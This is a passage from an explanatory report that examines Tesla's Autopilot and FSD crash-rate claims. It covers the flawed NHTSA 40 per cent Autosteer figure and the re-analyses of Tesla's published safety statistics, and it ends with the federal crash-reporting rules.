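News stories also cover long streaks without interventions. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reported on a Model 3 that had gone 20,000 miles without one. Its owner, from Washington, sells lidar equipment. Roth estimates that about 1.5 million cars in North America received a free trial of version 14.2. If every one of them drove 20,000 miles and needed a critical intervention every 1,950 miles on average, about 50 would complete the distance without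 one by chance.

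## The 40 per cent claim and the data behind it

Counting crashes involves much less guesswork than counting interventions, because an airbag either goes off or it doesn't. But calculating a crash rate also requires accurate mileage. In January 2017 NHTSA announced that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped by almost 40 per cent after the cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car centred in its lane. Quality Control Systems Corp. spent nearly two years obtaining the data, and its *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) explained what was wrong with the figure.

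### One paragraph and a chart

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. NHTSA opened an investigation that covered 43,781 Teslas and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), states that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

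NHTSA covered the crash rate in one short paragraph and a chart. Tesla had supplied mileage and airbag data for its 2014 to 2016 Model S and 2016 Model X cars with Autopilot, and NHTSA calculated how often airbags went off before and after Autosteer was installed. The chart showed 1.3 deployments per million miles before and 0.8 after, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. NHTSA published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles, so nobody could repeat the calculation or work out how much of the difference might be due to chance.

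According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The figure therefore applied to cars equipped with Autosteer, whose drivers may have used it for only a small part of the distance. Few people made that distinction. Musk tweeted NHTSA's sentence the same day, and Bloomberg ran a headline calling Autopilot "vindicated". In March 2018 Walter Huang died in California when his Model X hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. Tesla responded that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 per cent (Insurance Journal, 2018).

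Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought Tesla should add the necessary caveats if it kept citing the 40 per cent figure. Stanford CIS's *Tesla Keeps Using Disputed Crash Stat to Defend Autopilot* reproduces his remark that, if the figure was even close to true, it was "one of the biggest safety advances since the seat belt".

NHTSA rejected Tesla's reading in May 2018. It told reporters that it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. It had made only a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further. That was a sensible use of a rough calculation, but NHTSA had not told readers in 2017 that the calculation was rough, and by then Tesla had been quoting the result for more than a year.

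### Twenty-one months for a spreadsheet

Randy Whitfield, the statistician who runs Quality Control Systems, requested the data on 24 February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to most federal records. NHTSA said it expected to reply by 14 April but did not. On 28 June Whitfield sued its parent agency, the Department of Transportation. Three weeks later NHTSA refused the request.

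The agency relied on two exemptions in the law, according to *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that often works with Whitfield. One covers information that could cause a company competitive harm, and the other covers an agency's internal deliberations. Matthew Schwall, a Tesla engineering director, gave the court five arguments that the data could reveal company secrets.

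Judge Dabney Friedrich found neither exemption persuasive. On the exemption for internal deliberations, she wrote that NHTSA's reviewer seemed to have "simply divided" the airbag deployments by the miles. On 30 September 2018 she declined to decide the case for either side at that stage and told them to prepare for further proceedings. NHTSA then withdrew the confidentiality it had granted Tesla and released the data on 27 November, 641 days after the request.

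NHTSA often lost such disputes. Salon's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (2019) counted twelve lawsuits over the agency's records since 2007. Nine had ended, and NHTSA had to produce documents in all of them. The competitive harm argument can still succeed. In April 2026 a judge accepted part of it in a case brought by The Washington Post, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

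Whitfield has worked as a consultant for plaintiffs' lawyers, which might give him a reason to find fault with carmakers, though he said no client had funded the lawsuit. He put the data for all 43,781 cars online, so a reader who distrusts him can redo his calculations.

### How missing miles created a reduction

Whitfield published his report on 8 February 2019, about ten weeks before Musk promised a million robotaxis. The spreadsheet contained 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. That gives rates of 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles, a fall of 39 per cent, so NHTSA's arithmetic was correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. If the counts and mileages were right, the 95 per cent range for the reduction would run from about 21 to 52 per cent.

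The mileages were wrong. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which Autosteer was installed in each car. Tesla apparently gave two odometer readings instead, the last one before installation and the first one after it. Matching readings gave the mileage at installation, but if they differed, the miles between them could have been driven before or after it, and NHTSA counted them in neither period. Many cars had no earlier reading, and for these NHTSA ignored all the miles driven before the later reading but still counted the crashes.

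Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before a software update and 10,000 miles after it. The update has no effect on the crash rate, which stays at one per million miles. Half of the cars record their mileage at the moment of the update, and the other half send their first reading 2,000 miles later. For each car in that second half, an analyst who drops the unassigned miles loses all 10,000 miles from before the update but only 2,000 from after it.

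| | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| True crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miles counted | 5 million | 9 million |
| Calculated crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The useless update appears to have cut crashes by 44 per cent.

Tesla's real records had the same weakness. Whitfield sorted the cars by which readings they had:

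| Readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Later reading only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
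| All cars, including 135 with other faults in their records | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer for the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, but treated them as having driven zero miles in that period. It also counted three crashes before Autosteer for the cars with neither reading, although it apparently assumed that these had been sold with Autosteer already installed. Leaving out those 18 crashes lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and the reduction from 39 to 22 per cent.

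The 8,881 cars with a gap had about 59 million unassigned miles, 2.6 times the mileage before installation that NHTSA counted for them. These cars' crash rate rose by 61 per cent after installation if all the unassigned miles were driven before it, and fell by 77 per cent if they were all driven afterwards. Whitfield found that the gaps were overwhelmingly among cars with very little recorded driving before installation, and concluded that more of the missing miles came from that period.

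He called the whole 40 per cent reduction an artefact of the missing mileage. That may be right, but the data can't quite prove it. Dividing the 59 million miles equally would still leave those 8,881 cars with a 30 per cent fall. Across all the cars, the reduction would disappear if about 41 million missing miles belonged to the earlier period and none to the later one. The gaps were large enough for that, but nobody knows how the miles were divided.

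NHTSA should have had some warning of the problem. It wrote that about a third of the cars had been driven before they got Autopilot. Whitfield counted 28,904 such cars, or two-thirds, and NHTSA had included the miles driven before Autopilot for only about half of them.

### Did crashes become more common?

Only the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage at installation, 13 per cent of the total, allow a comparison with no missing miles. Their rate rose 59 per cent, from 0.76 airbag crashes per million miles to 1.21. The counts are small, and a simple calculation gives a 95 per cent range for the rise of about 4 to 140 per cent.

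Quality Control Systems Corp. also ran a logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the odds of an event. Whitfield counted each car's driving before and after installation as two separate observations and recorded whether an airbag had gone off in each. Adjusted for mileage, the odds of an airbag going off were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.57 to 3.8.

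The odds ratio of 2.4 is less trustworthy than the 59 per cent figure. Crashes doubled among the same number of cars, so the ratio would be about 2.0 without adjusting for mileage. The cars drove a quarter more miles after installation, so the adjustment should have lowered the ratio. The adjustment raised it because the model produced the absurd estimate that driving further made a crash less likely. Whitfield pointed this out himself and suggested that a crashed car covers fewer miles because it is being repaired or has been written off, or that even these records were too inaccurate to measure Autosteer's effect with confidence.

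A more serious problem with reading the 59 per cent increase as harm done by Autosteer is that the 5,714 cars include only those that survived long enough to receive the software. The group therefore leaves out a car wrecked in the summer of 2015, before it could receive Autosteer, but includes one wrecked in the spring of 2016. Whitfield noted that 83 of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before Autosteer were back on the road afterwards. If, for illustration, one airbag crash in three destroyed the car, the 32 recorded crashes would represent about 48 actual ones, the earlier rate would be about 1.14, and nearly all of the increase would disappear.

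The 5,714 cars may also have differed from the rest, and the records stop in July 2016, three months before Tesla changed the hardware that Autopilot runs on. Like NHTSA, Whitfield could measure only whether Autosteer was installed, because the data did not show when drivers used it. He did not claim to have proved that Autosteer was dangerous, and he wrote that he could not judge how trustworthy Tesla's data were.

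NHTSA could have done a better study by asking for the crash rates of the same models without Autopilot, which would have shown how much rates were changing for other reasons. Tesla may also have known each car's mileage when it crashed, which would have let analysts compare how far cars went before crashing with and without Autosteer. Whitfield also doubted that Tesla had heard about every crash, since a car wrecked at high speed in a rural area may be unable to send a report.

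### What insurance claims showed

One of those other reasons was automatic emergency braking, which Tesla switched on in March 2015, seven months before Autosteer. Cars therefore had it for the "after" miles but not for some of the "before" miles. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, recalled raising this objection soon after NHTSA announced its figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by 40 per cent. It is unlikely to have cut airbag crashes of all kinds by that much, but it could have contributed to a fall.

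Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on Tesla's odometer readings. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is funded by insurers like its sister organisation, the IIHS, examined claims for the Model S in a study it dates to 2017. The two institutes publicised the study in IIHS's *Reality check* (2018). After Tesla enabled Autopilot, claims for damage to the insured driver's own car became 13 per cent less frequent. Claims for damage to other people's property did not change, and neither did any of the three kinds of injury claim.

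This is some evidence that Autopilot helped, but the effect is a third of the size NHTSA reported and appears in only one of five kinds of claim. When five kinds are tested, the probability of at least one "significant" result by luck alone can be as high as one in four. HLDI also could not tell which owners had bought Autopilot or whether it was on when they crashed. If few drivers used it, the average would understate its effect on those who did. The "before" period lasted only nine months, and the cars did not have automatic braking for the first part of it.

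HLDI also compared Teslas with the company's first set of driver-assistance sensors to older ones that had none. Claims for injuries to other people were 21 per cent less frequent in the newer cars, but claims for injuries to the Tesla's own occupants were 29 or 39 per cent more frequent, depending on the type of cover. HLDI could not explain the increase. The two groups of cars evidently differed in a way the researchers had not measured, or the technology had an effect they did not expect.

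### The responses

In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Tesla complained that Whitfield had "dismissed" the data from all but 5,714 cars. It added that his analysis covered only about 0.5 per cent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019, and that its own recent safety reports showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on. Whitfield replied, "We dismissed nothing," and said he had accounted for every car and shown how NHTSA treated each group.

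Tesla had a fair point that nobody should apply the 59 per cent figure to later cars. But it had no answer to the main criticism, that the calculation for 2015 and 2016 was missing mileage data, which billions of miles driven afterwards cannot supply. In the same statement, Tesla also repeated the 40 per cent figure, nine months after NHTSA had said that it did not measure Autosteer's effectiveness.

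NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Niedermeyer wondered whether the agency had been incompetent or had colluded with Tesla, but offered no evidence of collusion. Smith told Insurance Journal that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more importance than anyone intended. That fits NHTSA's own account of why it made the comparison, but it does not explain why the agency withheld the numbers for 21 months. Publishing the two crash counts and two mileages in 2017 would have let others start checking them immediately.

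Whitfield also complained that NHTSA had shown no interest in reopening its investigation of Autopilot. The agency later began a new one, which analyzed crashes and driver behavior in detail. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Tesla concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

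## Tesla's own crash statistics and what re-analysis found

When Whitfield criticised the 40 per cent figure in 2019, Tesla answered that its own safety reports showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on. It had published these reports quarterly since 2018. Each gave an average distance between crashes but not the number of crashes or miles used to calculate it, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

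Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said happens in nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. For the first quarter of 2019, just before Musk promised a million robotaxis, it reported one crash per 2.87 million miles with Autopilot on. With Autopilot off, Teslas went 1.76 million miles per crash with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and 1.26 million without them. Tesla put the average for all American cars at 436,000 miles per crash.

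Autopilot therefore looked 6.6 times as safe as the average car, but only 1.6 times as safe as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. In Tesla's later claims, the advantage is also large against the average car and much smaller against another Tesla.

### What highway driving does to the figures

Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and that alone can make a system look safe. Suppose that drivers have one crash per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, which are Tesla's later estimates for the United States. Suppose also that a driver-assistance system is useless and changes neither rate. The shares of highway driving in this example are made up for illustration:

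| | With the useless system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on highways | 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Highway crashes per million miles driven | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Other crashes per million miles driven | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| All crashes per million miles driven | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Miles per crash | 1.25 million | 630,000 |

The system appears to make driving twice as safe.

The real shares for Autopilot were probably close to these. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93 per cent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30 per cent of the miles people drove themselves. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, combined those shares with a national study that had recorded 3,500 drivers in a peer-reviewed paper, *Normalizing Crash Risk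 of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). The national study found that crashes were about twice as common per mile off freeways as on them.

Between July 2018 and March 2021, the crash rate for Teslas using Autopilot averaged 43 per cent lower than for Teslas with only active safety features on. When Goodall adjusted the rates to reflect the same mix of roads, the difference shrank to 10 per cent. In individual quarters, the adjusted rate with Autopilot ranged from 32 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher.

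Goodall also adjusted for age, because few Tesla owners were under 25, the age group that crashes most. He estimated that Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11 per cent higher if its owners' ages had matched those of all licensed drivers. This matters more for comparing Teslas with the average car than for comparing Autopilot with manual driving, since he applied the same adjustment to both.

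The remaining 10 per cent is a rough estimate. Much of the driving in the MIT study took place around Boston, and Goodall had to treat every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. The result also depends heavily on how much more dangerous other roads are than freeways. Goodall's ratio of two came from severe or police-reportable crashes. Airbag crash counts in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dataset the company later compiled for European regulators, give a ratio of about 3.5 for manually driven Teslas in 2025. Using 3.5 in Goodall's formula makes Autopilot's crash rate about a third higher than that of manual driving. The early reports are therefore compatible with Autopilot having prevented some crashes, caused some or made no difference.

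### The figures Tesla rewrote

In early January 2023 Tesla replaced all its past figures. It explained in a footnote that it had found crashes in which no airbag or restraint deployed, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. It also put all driving without Autopilot into one category. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the new figures with the old ones, which Goodall recovered from the Internet Archive.

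The correction lowered Autopilot's crash rate by an average of 3.6 per cent, which is unremarkable. The rate for the new category, which combined manual driving with and without active safety features, was much stranger. Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive, so nearly all manual driving should have had at least one of these features running. The combined rate should therefore have been close to the old rate for driving with the features, which averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles. Instead it was 71.3, slightly above even the 69.7 for driving without them. In seven of the eleven quarters it was higher than both old rates, which merging the two groups could not have caused by itself.

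The change made Autopilot look better. For the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was about half that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features in the old figures. In the new figures, it was about a fifth of the rate for all manually driven Teslas. Goodall considered several explanations, including an unusual definition of "active safety features" and missing data, but could not tell which was right without more information from Tesla.

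### From ten times safer to seven

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, according to InsideEVs. Tesla put the national average at one per 702,000 miles or so. By those figures, its cars were about nine times as safe. Tesla's distance between crashes had fallen for three quarters in a row.

Tesla had already used the same method to make a slightly larger claim. On an earnings call in July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Reuters examined the claim in May 2026 and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Reuters found that the figure covered Autopilot as well as FSD, so easy highway miles driven on Autopilot, the older system, had improved a number Tesla was using to sell FSD.

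In November 2025, Tesla began reporting FSD separately on a new page that included crash counts. A few weeks earlier, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had called on companies to release more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD in North America. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions than in manual driving, seven times fewer minor ones, and five times fewer collisions off highways.

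| Report | System and roads | Miles per major crash | Tesla's US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Autopilot | 2.87 million | 436,000 | 6.6 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Autopilot and FSD | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 9.1 |
| November 2025 | FSD, all roads | 5.11 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
| November 2025 | FSD, highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| November 2025 | FSD, other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
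| Spring 2026 | FSD, all roads | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 |

In the November report, FSD's claimed advantage was 7.3 times overall but less than six times both on highways and off them. The overall figure was higher than either because of the road mix again. About 64 per cent of FSD's miles were on highways, while Tesla's national averages imply about 42 per cent for American drivers. If both had driven the same mix of roads, the claimed advantage would have been a little under six times.

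That same month, Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes", the seven-times claim expressed as a percentage, at the meeting where shareholders approved his pay package. According to Reuters, he said Tesla would look at the safety statistics and allow drivers to text at the wheel "in the next month or two". Six months later, Tesla had not done so.

Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to be performing fairly well, but that he put "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions" (*Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*).

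### Tesla's case

On its safety page, Tesla argues that the best test of FSD is to compare it with manually driven Teslas, because the cars belong to the same fleet and report crashes through the same system. It presents the comparison with the US average as a supporting estimate.

To calculate the US average, Tesla divides the miles that all American vehicles drove by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. The crashes come from a federal sample of police-reported collisions in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla considered two other federal databases, one consisting mostly of crashes that only damaged property (about 72 per cent in 2023) and the other covering only fatal crashes. It judged that tow-away crashes were the closest match to its own major collisions.

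The federal data do not divide roads into highways and others in the way Tesla does, so Tesla divides them using the proportions among its own manually driven cars. Those cars have about three minor collisions for every major one, and Tesla estimates the national rate of minor collisions by assuming the same ratio for American drivers in general. The claims about major, minor and off-highway collisions therefore all depend on one federal crash rate, and any error in it affects them all.

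Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could make the US average too high or too low. At least one of them makes the comparison less favourable to Tesla. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the true national crash rate must be higher than police records suggest. Underreporting is presumably less of a problem for crashes that need a tow truck. Tesla concludes that FSD's safety improvement is "clear and undeniable".

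By Tesla's preferred comparison, the improvement is much smaller than seven times. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the February 2026 figures. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had more than 16,000 major collisions in about 35 billion miles, or one per 2.2 million miles. Those without the features had 250 in 214 million miles, or one per 855,000. According to Electrek, Tesla's page that spring gave 5.3 million miles per major collision with FSD, 2.4 times the distance for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

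Tesla continued to advertise the larger ratio. By November 2026 it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla counts a crash in one of its own cars only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For other cars, it counts crashes that needed a tow truck, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. This makes the average driver look worse than Tesla's customers even if both crash equally often.

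Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and a former NHTSA statistician, measured the effect for Reuters. The federal data Tesla used also record whether airbags deployed, so he counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculations and agreed with them.

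Benedetti's figure applies to the older claim about Autopilot and FSD together, but Tesla used the same mismatched comparison for the seven-times claim. If the error is equally large in both, seven falls to about 2.4, and giving both groups the same mix of roads lowers it to about 1.9. This second calculation is approximate and is not Benedetti's. He warned that even a figure of three did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because Tesla's method had other flaws.

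### New cars against old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures quoted by Reuters. Between those two model years, nearly all carmakers started fitting features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring across their ranges. Koopman told Reuters that comparing the two groups was like boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

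Nobody has measured exactly how much the age difference contributes, but Tesla's own numbers show that FSD can explain only part of the advantage. With FSD off, a manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes 2.2 million miles between major collisions, 3.3 times the US average of 660,000. Tesla's figures implied an eightfold advantage for FSD in the spring of 2026, so dividing out that factor of 3.3 leaves at most a factor of 2.4 for FSD itself. The 3.3 includes the effects of newer cars, the tow-truck error and the differences between Tesla owners and other drivers.

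Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same correction to the highway figures in the November report. FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 1.5 million and about 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD therefore went 1.8 times as far between major collisions as those Teslas, and Koopman did not trust even that figure.

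Tesla treats its oldest cars as a stand-in for the average American car because they lack active safety features. He also noticed that off highways these cars went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla's figure for the national average was 505,000. The tow-truck error might explain the gap, or the owners might be more careful or live near safer roads, but whatever the reason, the two groups are not interchangeable.

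Koopman's argument about rural roads is weaker. He thought Tesla might have left dangerous rural roads out of its highway category, because its highway crash rate was much lower than its rate elsewhere, while NHTSA finds more deaths per mile on rural roads than on urban ones. But both sets of figures can be right, since many rural roads are not highways in Tesla's sense and crashes at higher speeds are more likely to kill. His complaint that Tesla had not defined a highway clearly enough for anyone to check is stronger.

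Tesla has also said FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. Researchers told Reuters the figure was meaningless because it assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each really is at least seven times safer.

### Crashes that may be missing

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. A car going 65 miles per hour travels about 480 feet in that time. Tesla's reason for the rule is that drivers need time to notice a danger and take control, so counting only crashes with FSD still on at impact would miss many that the software had caused. Five seconds may still be too short. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over but crashes seven seconds later, Tesla records a crash in manual driving.

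NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window, which is longer than Tesla's. A longer window would also count some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. Tesla could publish counts for both windows but hasn't, so outsiders don't know how many crashes fall between them.

Tesla's figures can also omit crashes entirely, because they depend on cars sending data to the company. Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that a poor mobile connection or damage to the car can prevent this, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. If this is common, the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing. Koopman also pointed to the lawsuit over Naibel Benavides Leon's death, in which Tesla claimed not to have a crash report that the car had in fact sent.

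Lost data are a serious problem for the comparison with the US average, because police can record a crash no matter how badly the car is damaged. They matter less for the comparison between FSD and manual driving, because Tesla would lose crashes from both groups.

Tesla would have to have missed a great many crashes for undercounting to explain FSD's whole advantage over manual driving. It counted 142 major highway collisions with FSD in the first ten months of 2025. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have had about 257 over the same distance, at their usual rate. To account for the difference, Tesla would have to have missed 115 crashes with FSD, nearly as many as it counted, and none in manual driving. It is quite possible that Tesla missed a smaller number, which would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

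### A driver with FSD and a driver without it

The remaining comparison is between the crash rates of Teslas with a human supervising FSD and Teslas with a human driving. Like any record of supervised driving, it cannot show how safe FSD would be unsupervised.

Tesla published the most detailed version of this comparison in its submission to European regulators. It covers airbag and restraint crashes in North America from January to October 2025, by road type. The manually driven cars all had active safety features.

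| Type of road | Crashes with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Difference (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45 per cent lower (34 to 54) |
| Main roads | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69 per cent lower (55 to 78) |
| Urban through streets | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50 per cent lower (41 to 57) |
| Local streets | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40 per cent lower (21 to 55) |

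Over all roads, cars with FSD on went 2.5 times as far between crashes. But FSD did 63 per cent of its driving on highways, compared with 46 per cent for manual driving. If both groups had driven the manual cars' mix of roads, the ratio would have been about 1.9, which means drivers with FSD on would still have had roughly half as many serious crashes per mile. This comparison doesn't use the faulty US average. The FSD group had 382 crashes, too many for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

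The main problem is that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Researchers told Reuters that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for humans. As a result, even on the same type of road, more of the difficult driving is done manually.

Such choices could in principle produce the whole difference. Suppose that, on a single type of road, a third of manual driving takes place in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or dense traffic, where crashes are four times as common. If drivers used a system only in easy conditions, its crash rate would be half that of manual driving even if it did nothing to improve safety. Real drivers are surely not that consistent, but smaller differences in weather, traffic, time of day and the drivers themselves could add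 up.

Drivers have plenty of room to choose when to use FSD. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion miles that Tesla had reported for FSD by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped for it and got a lifetime average of only about 2,200 miles per car. Many of those owners had presumably not bought FSD, and those who paid for it may be older, richer or more careful than those who did not. The cars may differ too. Tesla included FSD miles only from cars with its Hardware 4 computer but mentions no such limit for the manual group, so the cars in that group are probably older.

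In its European submission, Tesla acknowledged that it had not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It told regulators to read the results as "observational associations", not as evidence of cause and effect. That reading is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Tesla's public safety page, which claims a "clear and undeniable" improvement.

Some evidence suggests that the software itself makes a difference. On urban through streets, FSD's crash rate fell by 43 per cent between 2024 and 2025, after a major update, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. If drivers used FSD only in easy conditions throughout, that habit would not explain the fall. But Tesla also reports that FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over the same period, so different people may have been using it in different places.

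Early results from Europe point the same way. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reported 12 crashes in 102 million kilometres driven with FSD between April and August 2026. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 crashes in 1,296 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times as high. Adjusting for highway driving lowers the ratio to about 3.1. With only 12 FSD crashes, chance could have put the unadjusted ratio between about 2.4 and 8, and it had been 5.2 in July. Drivers also chose when to use FSD, which could bias the comparison.

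Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could equally make it look less safe than it is. A driver who is tired or has been drinking may switch it on for that reason, and Koopman cites anecdotal reports of drunk people using it to get home. FSD would then be doing some unusually dangerous driving. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, "Or not." He was writing before Tesla published its figures for each type of road, which make harm look less likely but don't resolve his main objection.

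Tesla already gives owners free trials of FSD, and it could use the next one to measure how FSD affects crashes. It would give the trial to a random half of the eligible cars and count every crash in both halves, whether or not FSD was on. The two groups would then have the same kinds of owners, roads and weather. Drivers who switched FSD off in the rain would no longer make it look safer, because any crashes they had would still count.

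## Crash reports required by federal law

Tesla decides which safety statistics it publishes, but federal law requires it to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The agency first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. NHTSA posts the reports online every month. Each report describes one crash, usually with a city, a month and a speed, so outsiders can check some of them against police accounts and local news.

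### Who reports, and which crashes

The order covered 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They make or operate cars with Level 2 assistance or a more automated system. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, or if someone tried to switch it on in that time. The other conditions, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), depend on the level of automation:

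| What happened | Level 3 and above | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report the next month | No report |
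| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Tesla's robotaxis fall in the first column even with a safety monitor on board, while FSD in a customer's car falls in the second. Tesla has to report a robotaxi that scrapes a pole, but not a customer's car that does the same with FSD on, so comparing the two counts would be meaningless.

The definition of a crash is broad. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the federal data classified this as a collision with a fixed object.

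A company has to report a crash it hears about from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts, so early reports change. Tesla first listed a July 2025 crash in Austin as property damage only and later added that someone had gone to hospital. It corrected two other reports by removing airbag deployments and tows that had not happened. Companies that fail to report truthfully and on time risk fines of up to $27,874 a day per violation.

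Early in 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but NHTSA loosened it instead. It gave companies five days to report the worst crashes, which some had previously had to report within one day, stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and introduced the $1,000 threshold. These changes took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened its Austin service, so all of Tesla's robotaxi reports follow the same rules. Waymo's reports span both sets of rules, so a drop in its count after that date could come from the new threshold alone.

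In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged. It defended the 30-second window, saying that control takes time to pass between car and driver and that the driver may be confused about which is driving. It also rejected proposals for independent verification of the reports, saying this would add to companies' work and delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, but mistakes still get through. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out that in Tesla's report on a June 2026 crash in Austin, the narrative describes the Tesla coming to a stop, but the form lists it as "Backing".

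### Crashes without miles

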